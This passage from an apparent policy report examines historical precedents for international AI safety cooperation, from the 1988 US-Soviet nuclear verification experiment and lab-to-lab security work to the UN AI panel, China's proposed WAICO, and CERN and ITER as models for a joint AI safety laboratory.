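Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, asked their nuclear scientists to develop verification techniques after meeting in Reykjavik in 1986. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined diplomats in Geneva the following year. In May 1988 the two foreign ministers signed an agreement on a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would explode one device at its own test site while a team from the other measured the yield, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

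In July the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of equipment for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, as photographs in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show. The Nevada test took place on 17 August and the Semipalatinsk test on 14 September. Hecker sat in the Nevada control room across from Viktor Mikhailov, the scientific leader of the Soviet delegation. Hecker hoped the American device would work without exceeding 150 kilotons, while Mikhailov hoped the Soviet cable would measure the explosion's yield accurately.

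The method protected the design of the weapon because the cable was in a separate hole and recorded only what happened in the surrounding rock. The US government praised its "nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). But the visitors needed some facts about the test. At yields near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between the device and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The position of the device inside its container can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The host therefore had to accept rules about where it put the device, and keeping these details secret would have ruined the measurement.

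The American equipment, CORRTEX, measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. Soviet seismic stations measured 140, and the Soviet press pointed out that the method the Americans distrusted had cleared the United States of a violation. The two results are compatible, since 163 is 1.16 times 140 and CORRTEX had an uncertainty factor of 1.3. But the Americans should have made the same allowance for Soviet tests that had looked slightly too large.

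### What the experiment changed

*Adventures in scientific nuclear diplomacy* (Hecker, 2011) credits the two explosions with removing the remaining obstacles to ratification. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules in June 1990, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September, and it took effect in December. The verification rules provide for both seismic monitoring and the cable method, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

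Van der Vink and Paine, by contrast, argue that well-calibrated seismic stations would have been about as accurate as the cable method, CORRTEX. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reached the same conclusion in 1988. CORRTEX works only when the host announces a test and lets foreigners drill beside it, so it cannot detect a secret one. A former Pentagon official said that some people in the government liked this limitation, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed talks on banning all tests. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

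The measurements thus seem to have mattered less than the politics. Bush's government could accept the treaty once it had its preferred method, and the scientists had met. Mikhailov thought the main result was "the chance for interpersonal communications with the American nuclear physicists". Before then, the Americans had only seen their Soviet counterparts briefly at a few conferences, where the Soviets said they worked for the Academy of Sciences.

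### How the laboratories began to work together

In 1990 Mikhailov invited visiting American scientists to Sarov, a closed city that did not appear on Soviet maps and was home to the country's first weapons laboratory. Hecker tried to get Washington's permission to explore cooperation, but made little progress until the Soviet Union began to collapse in 1991. Bush then began to worry that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their knowledge abroad. When Energy Secretary James Watkins raised this with the American laboratory directors that December, Hecker proposed that they and the Russian directors visit each other's laboratories, and Watkins agreed.

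The Russian directors came to the United States in February 1992, and the Americans flew to Sarov two weeks later. At Snezhinsk, the other Russian weapons laboratory, the scientists drafted a list of joint projects that included preventing unauthorised use of weapons and keeping them safe while they were dismantled. White House staff reportedly threw the document in a waste-paper basket. Hecker writes in *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs* that Watkins still let the laboratories work together, but only on fundamental science.

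The American and Russian laboratories began with experiments on strong magnetic fields and conferences on computer modelling. In late 1993 the Sarov laboratory used FedEx to send Los Alamos an explosive device for one of the experiments, according to *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. Los Alamos and Sarov eventually produced more than 400 papers and conference presentations. The research was useful in itself, and it let each side judge the other's competence before they discussed more sensitive subjects.

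### Securing the material

The more urgent danger was theft. In *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe*, Hecker told CISAC that the Soviet Union had left about 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kilograms of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. The weapons had serial numbers and guards, but the material was spread over hundreds of sites and buildings in many forms. An inventory error of 0.001% would be 15 kilograms. If the missing material was plutonium, that would be enough for two bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki, which contained six kilograms.

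Russia's atomic energy ministry had declined the US government's help with this material, insisting that it was in control. But in 1994 Hecker got money and support from Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy, and that June he signed the first contracts with three Russian institutes. The contracts provided American money and technical help for a system of protection, control and accounting. Protection means barriers and guards, control means limiting who can reach the material, and accounting means measuring it and keeping records to detect any loss.

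The laboratories started at civilian institutes, which could improve their security quickly. Americans and Russians looked for weak points together, then designed and installed equipment. Russian scientists also visited the plutonium facility at Los Alamos to see how the Americans did the same job. Early successes at Sarov and at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow led to work at naval and rocket-force sites that held warheads. The Russian navy admitted only a few Americans at first and made them promise to keep the work secret, even from colleagues at their own laboratories, as Roth (2016) recounts in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*.

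In December 1994 the two governments signed a separate agreement to exchange technical information about warhead safety and security. It covered unclassified information, so the laboratories could discuss how to prevent accidents and theft without showing each other weapon designs. After both countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, President Bill Clinton also let the laboratories compare how they kept old weapons safe and reliable without testing them.

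The former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, shows why the American and Russian laboratories needed each other. In 1998 Hecker found an abandoned guard post there and kilometres of trenches that thieves had dug to steal copper cable. Only the Russians knew what nuclear material they had left behind, but Moscow did not want to send them back because it was afraid of being held liable for the damage from Soviet tests. Hecker used a photograph of the guard post to persuade his Russian colleagues, and the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan then worked together to secure the site.

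The programme's overall effect is hard to measure. Hundreds of American specialists worked on it over 17 years, but Hecker gives the size of the Soviet stockpile, not how much of it the laboratories secured. No major nuclear disaster followed the Soviet collapse, which Hecker credits mainly to Russian nuclear workers, who stayed at their posts even when they went six months without pay. Roth thinks the risk of nuclear terrorism would probably be much higher without the joint work. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how many thefts the work prevented.

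### How it ended

Cooperation declined during the 2000s as bureaucratic obstacles grew. Russia's security services restricted American access, and the Russian nuclear complex needed foreign money less than before. In 2014 the United States stopped cooperating with Russia on nuclear energy because of the conflict in Ukraine. Russia responded by ending most of the work on nuclear security, partly because of older disagreements about how to carry out that work.

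In 2015 the Russian scientists writing a joint history with Hecker told him that political circumstances no longer allowed them to publish one book together. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* notes that neither government marked the experiment's thirtieth anniversary in 2018, though veterans in Snezhinsk sent Hecker their congratulations. A scientist at Sarov warned that Russia would probably spend less on nuclear security once the Americans left.

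A similar programme with China ended much sooner. Hecker visited Chinese laboratories in 1994, and the two countries began working together to protect nuclear material. They demonstrated a joint system at a civilian site in Beijing in 1998. The next year a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of penetrating American weapons laboratories for decades. A group at Stanford disputed the evidence, but all scientific cooperation between the laboratories stopped. When it resumed in 2004, it included only China's civilian institutes.

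Hecker considers the Cox Report a mistake that deprived the United States of one of its few views into China's weapons programme. But his account also gives sceptics some support. He writes that Chinese visitors wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories along American lines. Rules against disclosing classified facts do not prevent this kind of learning. In AI, a long staff exchange could teach a rival how a leading company organises its research, even if nobody copied any files.

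### Conditions then and now

The order of events suggests that political support mattered more to the programme's success than the trust and friendship that Hecker credits with much of it. The scientists met in 1988 because their governments told them to, and Washington showed little interest in Hecker's proposals until the president had a reason to want them. DeVolpi (2012), in *Discussions in scientific nuclear diplomacy*, adds that American weapons laboratories had "systematically opposed" such overtures during the Cold War. Friendship did help the laboratories move quickly when the Soviet Union collapsed, because the scientists already knew whom to call, but it could not save the programme in 2014.

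American and Chinese AI researchers have plenty of personal contact through joint papers and the IDAIS meetings, but much less political support. Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI, but a recent congressional report on research security reminds Hecker of the Cox Report. Even on nuclear security, competition between the two countries has "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), a non-profit that hosted a meeting of American and Chinese experts near Beijing in July.

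The work on nuclear material depended on American money and Russian weakness, because Russia would hardly have let Americans into its warhead stores if it could have paid for the improvements itself. China's leading AI companies are not in that position, so American money would not buy similar access. The locks and the 1988 experiment are better precedents, since the Soviet Union was still a superpower then and took part for its own security.

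Cooperation also depends on how far apart the partners are technically. Hecker thought scientific projects were riskier with China than with Russia because China's programme was less advanced and could learn more. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45. American and Chinese AI developers are much closer to each other, so each has less to learn from the other. But a country that is only months ahead may be especially reluctant to share anything that could help its rival catch up.

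Cooperation on AI safety faces two difficulties that the nuclear laboratories did not. Private companies own most frontier models, whereas governments controlled the nuclear weapons and could order scientists to cooperate. Seismic stations anywhere in the world could also detect a 150-kiloton explosion, but a training run produces no comparable signal that other countries could detect.

Even so, the two countries could try a small version of the 1988 experiment. Each would train a harmless model on public data in its own data centre while engineers from both sides measured the compute with their own tools. At the chip speed in the earlier example, 100 chips running for three days would do about 10²² operations, far below any likely limit. The engineers would learn how accurate their tools were before a treaty depended on them, whereas the Americans and Soviets ran their experiment 14 years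 after signing their treaty. Like CORRTEX, the tools would only measure activity that the host had declared, so the countries would need other ways to find a secret training run.

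## United Nations bodies and China's World AI Cooperation Organization

The 1988 nuclear tests involved two governments, and the AI institutes' Network has ten members. Most countries belong to no such arrangement, although people everywhere use frontier models. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) counts 118 countries, about three in five UN members, that are left out of existing international initiatives on AI governance.

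The UN has created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue to cover every country, and its Secretary-General, António Guterres, wants to add a fund. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can apply to join. None of the four seems to have paid for safety research so far, but their rules differ in what they would allow.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can do about safety research |
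|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Review research that others have done |
| UN Global Dialogue | Governments, companies, scientists and campaigners | Discuss it |
| Proposed UN fund | Undecided | Pay for it indirectly, through computing and training |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Commission and fund it, if the members agree |

### A panel that reads and a dialogue that talks

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory group on AI in 2023, and a year later it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. According to Fudan University, the panel's job is to combine scattered research into a common base of facts, and the dialogue then discusses policy. The panel therefore has no mandate to commission an experiment, even if it finds that nobody has done an important one.

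Guterres proposed the panel's 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them. No more than two can have the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese together hold at most a tenth of the seats. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations. By contrast, ten of the 14 people on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee work in China or North America.

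The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report in July. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the report covers seven areas, including opportunities as well as risks, and warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. According to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, they described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that develop no AI.

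A free and reasonably neutral summary is useful to a small country's ministry, which may have nobody who can follow the technical literature. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the panel is not a wholly independent second opinion. Its wider membership may still eventually lead it to different conclusions, especially on how to weigh future dangers against present ones.

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Camelli and de Mooij call the dialogue a "non-negotiating format". Participants exchange practices and review evidence but do not draft treaties. Governments could therefore hear the panel's warning about safeguards without committing to act on it. In their submissions before the session, governments had put capacity-building ahead of safety, unlike most other groups.

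Four parts of the UN system, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, jointly run the dialogue (United Nations, 2026). The UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions and these bodies' existing staff. It could hardly pay for research as well.

Camelli and de Mooij propose that governments use the dialogue's first two sessions to prepare a "roadmap" with six annexes. One annex would be a common framework for testing frontier models, which the panel and national regulators would write together. It would set shared risk categories and define when developers must disclose information. Of the UN proposals, this framework comes closest to joint work on safety techniques, and it would give the many countries without a testing institute some say in how others test.

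The plan would require governments to negotiate the annexes, but the General Assembly designed the dialogue to exclude negotiation. Governments would need to change the dialogue's mandate or negotiate the text elsewhere. The second session is in New York in May 2027, ten months after the first, which leaves little time for either.

### A fund for computing and skills

The case for a UN fund starts with the uneven distribution of AI data centres. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have no such data centre, according to International Telecommunication Union figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite. At a New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres asked for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI, which would help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power.

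The fund was still a plan that summer. When Guterres introduced the panel's report, he said he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build capacity (United Nations, 2026). Camelli and de Mooij had suggested a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits, linked to regional centres, shared compute and data sets in many languages. A voluntary fund would, like CEPI, have to persuade donors to renew their pledges, but without an epidemic to make the need feel urgent.

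Safety research is not among the fund's stated purposes, and Camelli and de Mooij's scheme puts model testing and funding in separate annexes. But a university that receives compute to build a health chatbot in Kiswahili can also use it to check whether the chatbot gives dangerous advice. Its staff could also test AI judges, which did badly in Kiswahili in the Network's third exercise. Such tests build local skills and improve safety, so donors could probably support them without taking anything away from what governments ranked first.

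The sums need not be large. One per cent of $3 billion is $30 million, nearly as much as the Alignment Project's total funding. But unless the fund's rules set aside such a share, safety researchers would have to compete with schools, hospitals and farms for the same computers and would usually lose.

### From a speech in Shanghai to a treaty

Chinese premier Li Qiang announced the proposal for WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to Fudan University. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and reports that the organisation operates outside the UN system, though Guterres attended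 the ceremony.

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, the Chinese government counted 38 founding members.

Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) announced that WAICO had been created the day after the first states signed its founding agreement. This was legally premature, because the agreement takes effect only after three states ratify it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still described the organisation as in preparation, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*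 (2026).

Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing. *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026) gives the text of the decision. If no other country has accepted since, WAICO needs one more acceptance to exist legally. With 36 other signatories, that will probably happen soon.

### What the WAICO agreement says about safety

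Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The agreement gives the organization four purposes: making AI available to all, creating fair conditions for its development, narrowing the gap between countries, and jointly addressing risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Military AI is outside the organization's remit.

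Safety is among WAICO's purposes, but its list of activities does not include safety research. The organisation will match countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, help members build capacity, and bring their strategies, rules and technical standards closer together. It will also support the UN's work, cooperate with other international bodies, and strengthen cooperation in AI science and technology, including open-source software. Joint safety research would fit under science and technology if the members wanted it.

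Chinese officials' statements suggest that they will start elsewhere. Xi Jinping called WAICO a response to the Global South, meaning mainly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Guo said it would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for those countries. This matches what governments told the UN they wanted, which is probably why so many signed so quickly.

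The agreement gives WAICO the structure it needs to run a research programme. A Council of all the members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also create further bodies, so a safety institute or a grants committee would not require a new treaty. Members first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a proposal needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, and at least two thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and if all 26 vote, a proposal needs 18 votes in favour.

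China has no veto under these rules and, unlike members of the nuclear fuel programme FIDES-II, would not get extra votes by paying more. A group of African and Asian members could in theory vote for a programme on AI-enabled fraud in their own languages, for example, even if China preferred to spend the money on data centres. In practice China will have more influence at WAICO than its one vote gives it, because it is the host and founder, and other members may be reluctant to outvote the country that supplies much of their technology.

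Nobody has announced a budget for WAICO. Members will pay annual contributions on the scale used by the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency, which has ten classes of countries and an additional one for the least developed. The Council may adjust contributions for a country's ability to pay. WAICO can also earn revenue from its projects, and the Council may accept money from companies, individuals, other governments and international organisations if the gift does not distort WAICO's aims. An AI company could therefore pay for safety research through WAICO, which would raise the same questions about donors' influence as OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

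A member must give at least a year's notice to leave and must still pay what it owes. Such a treaty should be harder to abandon than the Alignment Project was. The organisation could also last for decades without doing much, as international organisations sometimes do.

Magliveras thinks WAICO may have the most influence by setting rules. He argues that if its members agreed on binding principles for AI, the UN could hardly exclude the organisation from its own discussions. That is possible, but the members have so far agreed on broad purposes and may find it much harder to agree on binding rules. Shared technical standards seem a more likely early result, and they would affect safety if they specified how developers must test a model before selling it to a member government.

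### Washington outside both tracks

The United States opposes the UN's role in AI and has stayed out of WAICO. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against it. American scientists can still serve on the panel, because members do not represent their governments.

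The American objection does not fit the panel or the dialogue well, since neither controls anything. The panel summarises published research, and the dialogue is not allowed to negotiate. The objection makes more sense as a prediction about later steps, since Camelli and de Mooij, for example, want the dialogue to lead to disclosure requirements for developers.

The United States and China visibly diverged in July 2026. The UN opened its dialogue in Geneva in the second week of the month, and ten days later China gathered WAICO's founders in Shanghai. Brookings described "a widening US-China divide" in the title of its briefing on the summer's summits. From the Chinese side, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese approach of open-source models and inclusive development with an American one of export controls. This contrast is too favorable to China.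 The United States also belongs to the Network, and in September it agreed to direct talks with China on AI risks. It appears to object less to cooperation than to forums in which it has one vote among many.

American opposition is a minor problem for the UN panel, because its members can read published research without permission. It would be a more serious problem for any universal body that wanted to do experiments, because American companies hold many of the frontier models and are unlikely to give access to an organisation that their government opposes. WAICO could still study open-weight models without American consent, including the Chinese ones that many of its members probably use. Those members would benefit from knowing how well the models' safeguards work in languages such as Amharic or Lao.

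### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to work through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. The group brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, and Britain holds its presidency in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, said Britain would use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The plan, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

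The plan has no fund, and joint research is not one of its four subjects. Two of the subjects would still create a need for joint research, because disclosure requires a common definition of an incident and independent checks require methods that both sides trust. Britain coordinates the Network and could offer its testing guide as a starting point. China and Russia, both G20 members, had no part in writing that guide and may want to change it.

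The G20 includes India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, so it reaches well beyond the countries that build frontier models. The American position will be the hardest obstacle. Donald Trump sees regulation as a threat to innovation and would probably resist a compact that resembled global regulation. He might more readily accept shared tools for checking models than a list of duties for developers.

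### Breadth against speed

At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, ministers and officials discussed what countries without frontier developers can contribute to safety (Digital Watch, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, 2026). Sangbu Kim of the World Bank said that poorer countries often receive systems that companies built for other conditions and risk tolerances. Mathias Cormann, who heads the OECD, said that inclusion and objective evidence build trust.

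Josephine Teo of Singapore gave an example from aviation. A large aircraft such as the A380 leaves turbulence behind it, so someone had to research and test how far back the next plane should fly. Singapore does not build the A380 but needed to know the answer because the aircraft uses its airport. Countries that use AI but don't build it are in a similar position. They see failures that the developer never looked for. The Kenyan fraud tasks in the Network's third exercise are a modest example.

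Large organisations also have more buying power than small ones. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that the rest of the world has more people and more economic weight than the leading AI countries. If enough governments refused to buy models that had not passed certain tests, developers would have a commercial reason to run those tests, but a few small countries could not create that incentive. This would only work if members were willing to go without a useful product, and governments that joined WAICO to get more AI may not be willing.

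The arguments against universal bodies are that they are bad at keeping secrets and slow to act. Suppose a group shares the details of a test for hacking ability, and each member has a 2% chance per year of leaking them. With ten members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). With WAICO's 38 members it is about 54%, and with all 193 UN members it is 98%. The 2% is invented, and real risks would differ greatly between members, but the chance of a leak rises with membership at any plausible figure. Russia, Iran and the United States are also unlikely to give one another the details of such a test.

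Larger bodies have also tended to be slower, though size alone does not explain the UN's pace. The UN took about three years to go from its advisory group to a preliminary report, while the Network's members were running a joint test within six months of its announcement. The OECD, which has far fewer members than the UN, already has reports from 25 organisations in nine countries on how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI. But WAICO went from proposal to signature in under a year with 29 countries, helped by one government that badly wanted the organisation and wrote the invitations. A small membership does not guarantee speed either, as the long gap since the Network's last joint exercise shows.

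The objection about leaks hardly applies to areas of mutual interest, such as filters for training data, which become more useful as more countries take part. In *Moving beyond competition*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) therefore recommend cooperating domain by domain instead of seeking one framework for everything.

Under this kind of division of labour, small groups would run the sensitive experiments and everyone else would use the conclusions. Outsiders would have to trust results they cannot check, from groups whose priorities they did not set. Regional bodies might reduce that problem. Malaysia used its 2025 chairmanship of ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, to set up an ASEAN AI Safety Network. Its minister Gobind Singh Deo said such institutions must keep their expertise when governments change. A regional network could pay for a few specialists whom several countries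 trust and send them to work with the groups that hold the sensitive material. Most of those countries could not afford such a team alone.

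## CERN, ITER and the proposals for a joint AI safety laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets 25 states share machines that none of them would build alone. People who want countries to study AI safety in one institution often take it as their model. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a less encouraging example. Its members mostly contribute parts instead of money, and it is about 18 years behind its original schedule. The phrase "CERN for AI" refers to several different proposals, and those that have attracted public money so far are not mainly about safety.

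### The rules of CERN

After the Second World War, no European country could afford to match American accelerators on its own. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* traces CERN to 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a shared laboratory at a conference in Lausanne. Governments signed a provisional agreement in February 1952, and the full treaty took effect in September 1954.

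CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to fundamental research. CERN may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. These two rules support each other, since a laboratory that does no military work has little need for secrecy, and publishing all results makes it poorly suited to designing weapons. The one exception to this openness is that a member may withhold its own information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

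Each member state has one vote on CERN's Council. Most decisions need a simple majority, but approving the budget takes two thirds of the votes cast, and all existing members must agree to admit a new one. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government.

Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years. CERN is asking its members for 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, or roughly £1.15 billion. Germany pays 20.4% of this, Britain 15.1% and France 13.0%, while Estonia pays 0.17%, about 2 million francs. The three largest contributors provide almost half the money but have three of the 25 votes. If every state voted, the 17 smallest contributors could pass a budget while paying less than 23% of it. The large countries have accepted this for seventy years, probably because their physicists use the machines heavily and the other members could do little with a budget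 that Germany refused to fund.

CERN's treaty also partly deals with free riding. A state that joins late must pay extra towards equipment the existing members have already bought, which reduces those members' contributions. A state that owes more than two years' payments normally loses its vote. But any country can read the published results without joining, so members are paying for a say in what CERN builds and for their scientists' place in the experiments. Ten more countries, including the nuclear-armed rivals India and Pakistan, pay smaller sums for a limited role.

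### The break with Russia

Soviet and Russian scientists worked with CERN for more than half a century. The first formal agreement dates from 1967, in the middle of the Cold War, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Russian workers melted down more than a million old Soviet navy shell casings and machined the brass for part of one detector.

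Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member. The CERN Council suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023, the Council decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire the following year (CERN, 2023). Russian citizens could stay if they worked for an institute in another country.

About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine. Around 90 found posts in Europe or the United States that let them stay, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million francs a year for running the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs that Russia had promised for upgrades. These sums are small for CERN, but replacing people who knew how particular parts of a detector worked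 took longer, with more than two years spent passing on their knowledge.

The Council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, because it is an international organisation with its own agreement. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that this agreement continues under restrictions from 2022, which allow existing work but no new joint projects. Critics want CERN to end this cooperation too, because Russia provides nearly 80% of the Dubna institute's budget and the institute works with sanctioned organisations. Supporters want to keep one channel open for after the war.

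CERN's ban on military work did not protect it from political disputes, because its members objected to what the Russian state was doing elsewhere and to Russian institutes' support for it. An AI laboratory with American and Chinese members would face the same danger in any crisis over Taiwan. It would be wise not to depend on any one country's staff for an essential system.

### ITER, paid for in parts

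ITER grew out of a 1985 summit in Geneva between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed to promote joint research on fusion. It is meant to produce ten times as much heat from fusion as it puts into the fuel, 500 megawatts from 50. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in November 2006. The European Union, as host, covers about 45% of the construction cost and each of the others about 9%.

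Members contribute roughly 90% of this in kind. Each has an agency that orders components from its own industry and ships them to France. Like the virtual common pot in research funding, this lets a minister say the money stays at home. It also led several members to want a share of the most interesting parts. Six of the seven made superconducting wire for the magnets. South Korea and Europe divided the nine steel sectors of the vacuum vessel, the ring-shaped chamber that will hold the hot fuel. These sectors have to fit together to within millimetres.

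| Plan made in | Start of operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About €5 billion for construction |
| 2016 | 2025 | About €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | About €5 billion more |

The dates are not quite comparable, because the machine due to start in 2034 should be more complete than the one planned for 2025. The delay to experiments with the final fuel is shorter, from 2035 to 2039. The costs are even less certain, since members do not have to report what they spend on the parts they supply. In 2018 an official at the US Department of Energy put the total at $65 billion, almost three times the ITER organisation's own figure.

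The arrangement delayed ITER partly because nobody was fully in charge. The central team in France was responsible for the design but did not control the members' agencies. If it changed a component, one member's costs could rise while all seven members benefited, so that member's agency had a reason to resist. A critical outside review in 2013 led to a new director-general, who obtained more authority over the agencies and a reserve fund to pay for changes.

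In 2022 ITER's engineers found that the edges of some vacuum vessel sectors were too uneven to weld as planned, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked. The first sector was already in place, and they lifted it out for repair in 2023. Contributions in kind do not explain all of ITER's problems. It is the first machine of its type and size, the pandemic closed factories, and a single buyer can also receive defective pipes. But a single buyer can more easily switch suppliers or order a complete vessel from one firm.

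In return, each ITER member has access to all the intellectual property the project generates, although most pay only 9% of the cost. Members' companies also learn by making the parts. World production of niobium-tin wire, which is needed for the strongest magnets, rose from about 15 tonnes a year to about 100 as factories in six member economies learned to make it. China supplied some of that wire and is now building its own fusion machine in Hefei.

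ITER has also survived political conflict between its members. Russia delivered a nine-metre ring magnet in early 2023, a year after its invasion of Ukraine. The ITER agreement has no procedure for expelling a member, and the other members needed the magnet. Dividing the manufacture of parts among the members slowed the project, but it also made the project hard to break up. The United States and China are both full members of ITER, while no joint AI laboratory includes both countries.

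An AI laboratory should prefer money to contributions in kind. If one member supplied American chips and another Chinese ones, engineers would have to adapt their software to both and could not easily use the two together in a single training run. Contributions in kind make more sense for work that can be done separately, such as safety tests in a member's own language.

### A laboratory for safety alone

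The AI Safety Project, proposed in 2023, is the most direct application of CERN's model to AI safety. It would be a large institution with its own compute and engineers, and would recruit leading researchers to work on making AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. It would get access to frontier models through agreements with the companies. Its supporters expected that countries acting separately would fund too little of this work.

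The project would not have to be a treaty organisation. The American and British governments, AI companies and non-profits could start it and bring in more countries later. It would publish findings that matter for safety, but to attract members it could let them jointly own or cheaply license its commercially valuable inventions.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has supported the general idea for years. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would favour a pause if every other leading company agreed to one. He said "I think so", and that he had always hoped developers would collaborate "in a scientific way" as they approached human-level AI, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). But Google has not offered money or models to a joint safety laboratory.

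### A general research centre

Elliot Jones, writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, considers a broader institution. It would have its own data centres and give researchers from countries with little compute a place to work. It could produce benchmarks, auditing tools and data sets for detecting bias, which companies have little reason to supply. It could also compare models from different companies, which no single company can do well.

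Jones would include the social effects of AI as well as technical faults, and doubts that a laboratory could find all of them. Some harms appear only when a hospital or an employer uses a system in a particular way. A laboratory might also distract governments from regulation if they expected too much of it. These are good reasons to limit what such a centre promises, but not strong reasons against building it, since a research laboratory like CERN is not expected to regulate.

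In Europe, the phrase has come to mean something more commercial. In 2024 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a European AI Research Council to pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN", according to *CERN for AI* by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. CFG has worked out the most detailed version of the idea. Its *Building CERN for AI* proposes spending €30–35 billion over three years on a laboratory that would develop trustworthy frontier models. EU countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would control it. Reliability is central to the plan, but so are competitiveness and independence from American and Chinese suppliers.

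The Commission has started something much smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is a network with no central site. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* puts its funding at €107 million. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* describes RAISE as the Commission's "CERN for AI", but its main purpose is to help scientists in other fields use AI. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at Aachen, has campaigned for a central laboratory. In February 2026 he and his colleague Morten Irgens asked the EU not to dilute or repackage the idea, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

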